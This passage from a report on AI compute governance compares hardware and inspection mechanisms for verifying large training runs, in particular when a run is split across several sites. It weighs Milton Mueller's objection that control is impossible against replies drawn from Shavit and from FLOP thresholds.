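| Mechanism | Readiness | Effect of splitting a run across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Available now | More places to visit |
| Power monitoring | Available now for rough detection | Less to detect at each site |
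| Chip register | Near term | Little |
| Counter of operations on each chip | Needs research | Little, if somebody adds up the totals |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research | Little in principle; more complicated records |
| Approval of each run by several governments, enforced by the chips | Speculative | Unclear |

Most of the mechanisms that would cope best with dispersion are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Even if work began now, that would take until mid-2032 at the earliest. Inspections and a basic register could come sooner, but governments would have to agree to them.

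Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The agreement does not show that they have discussed verifying training runs.

### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects that governments could not control AI computing without controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

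A rule can cover much less than all computing. Shavit's scheme deliberately leaves out personal computers and applies only to specialised data centre chips. These chips come from a few factories, cost tens of thousands of dollars each and mostly belong to organisations that already keep records of them. A frontier training run still needs hundreds of thousands of them, even if they are spread over several sites.

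The strength of this reply depends on the size of run that a government wants to control. For a run of 10^26 FLOP or more, the reply seems right, because even Folding@home at its peak could have supplied only about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, Mueller has a much better case, since Covenant-72B's volunteers have already supplied half that much compute over the internet. As algorithms improve, the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling towards the range where he is right.

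Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if ordinary gaming chips became useful for large training runs, inspectors might have to monitor consumer hardware, which would seriously harm privacy. They expect informants or intelligence agencies to notice an attempt to combine so many machines. That may be true of a secret project, but one like Folding@home would be public, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to deal with thousands of owners who had each contributed a little computing power.
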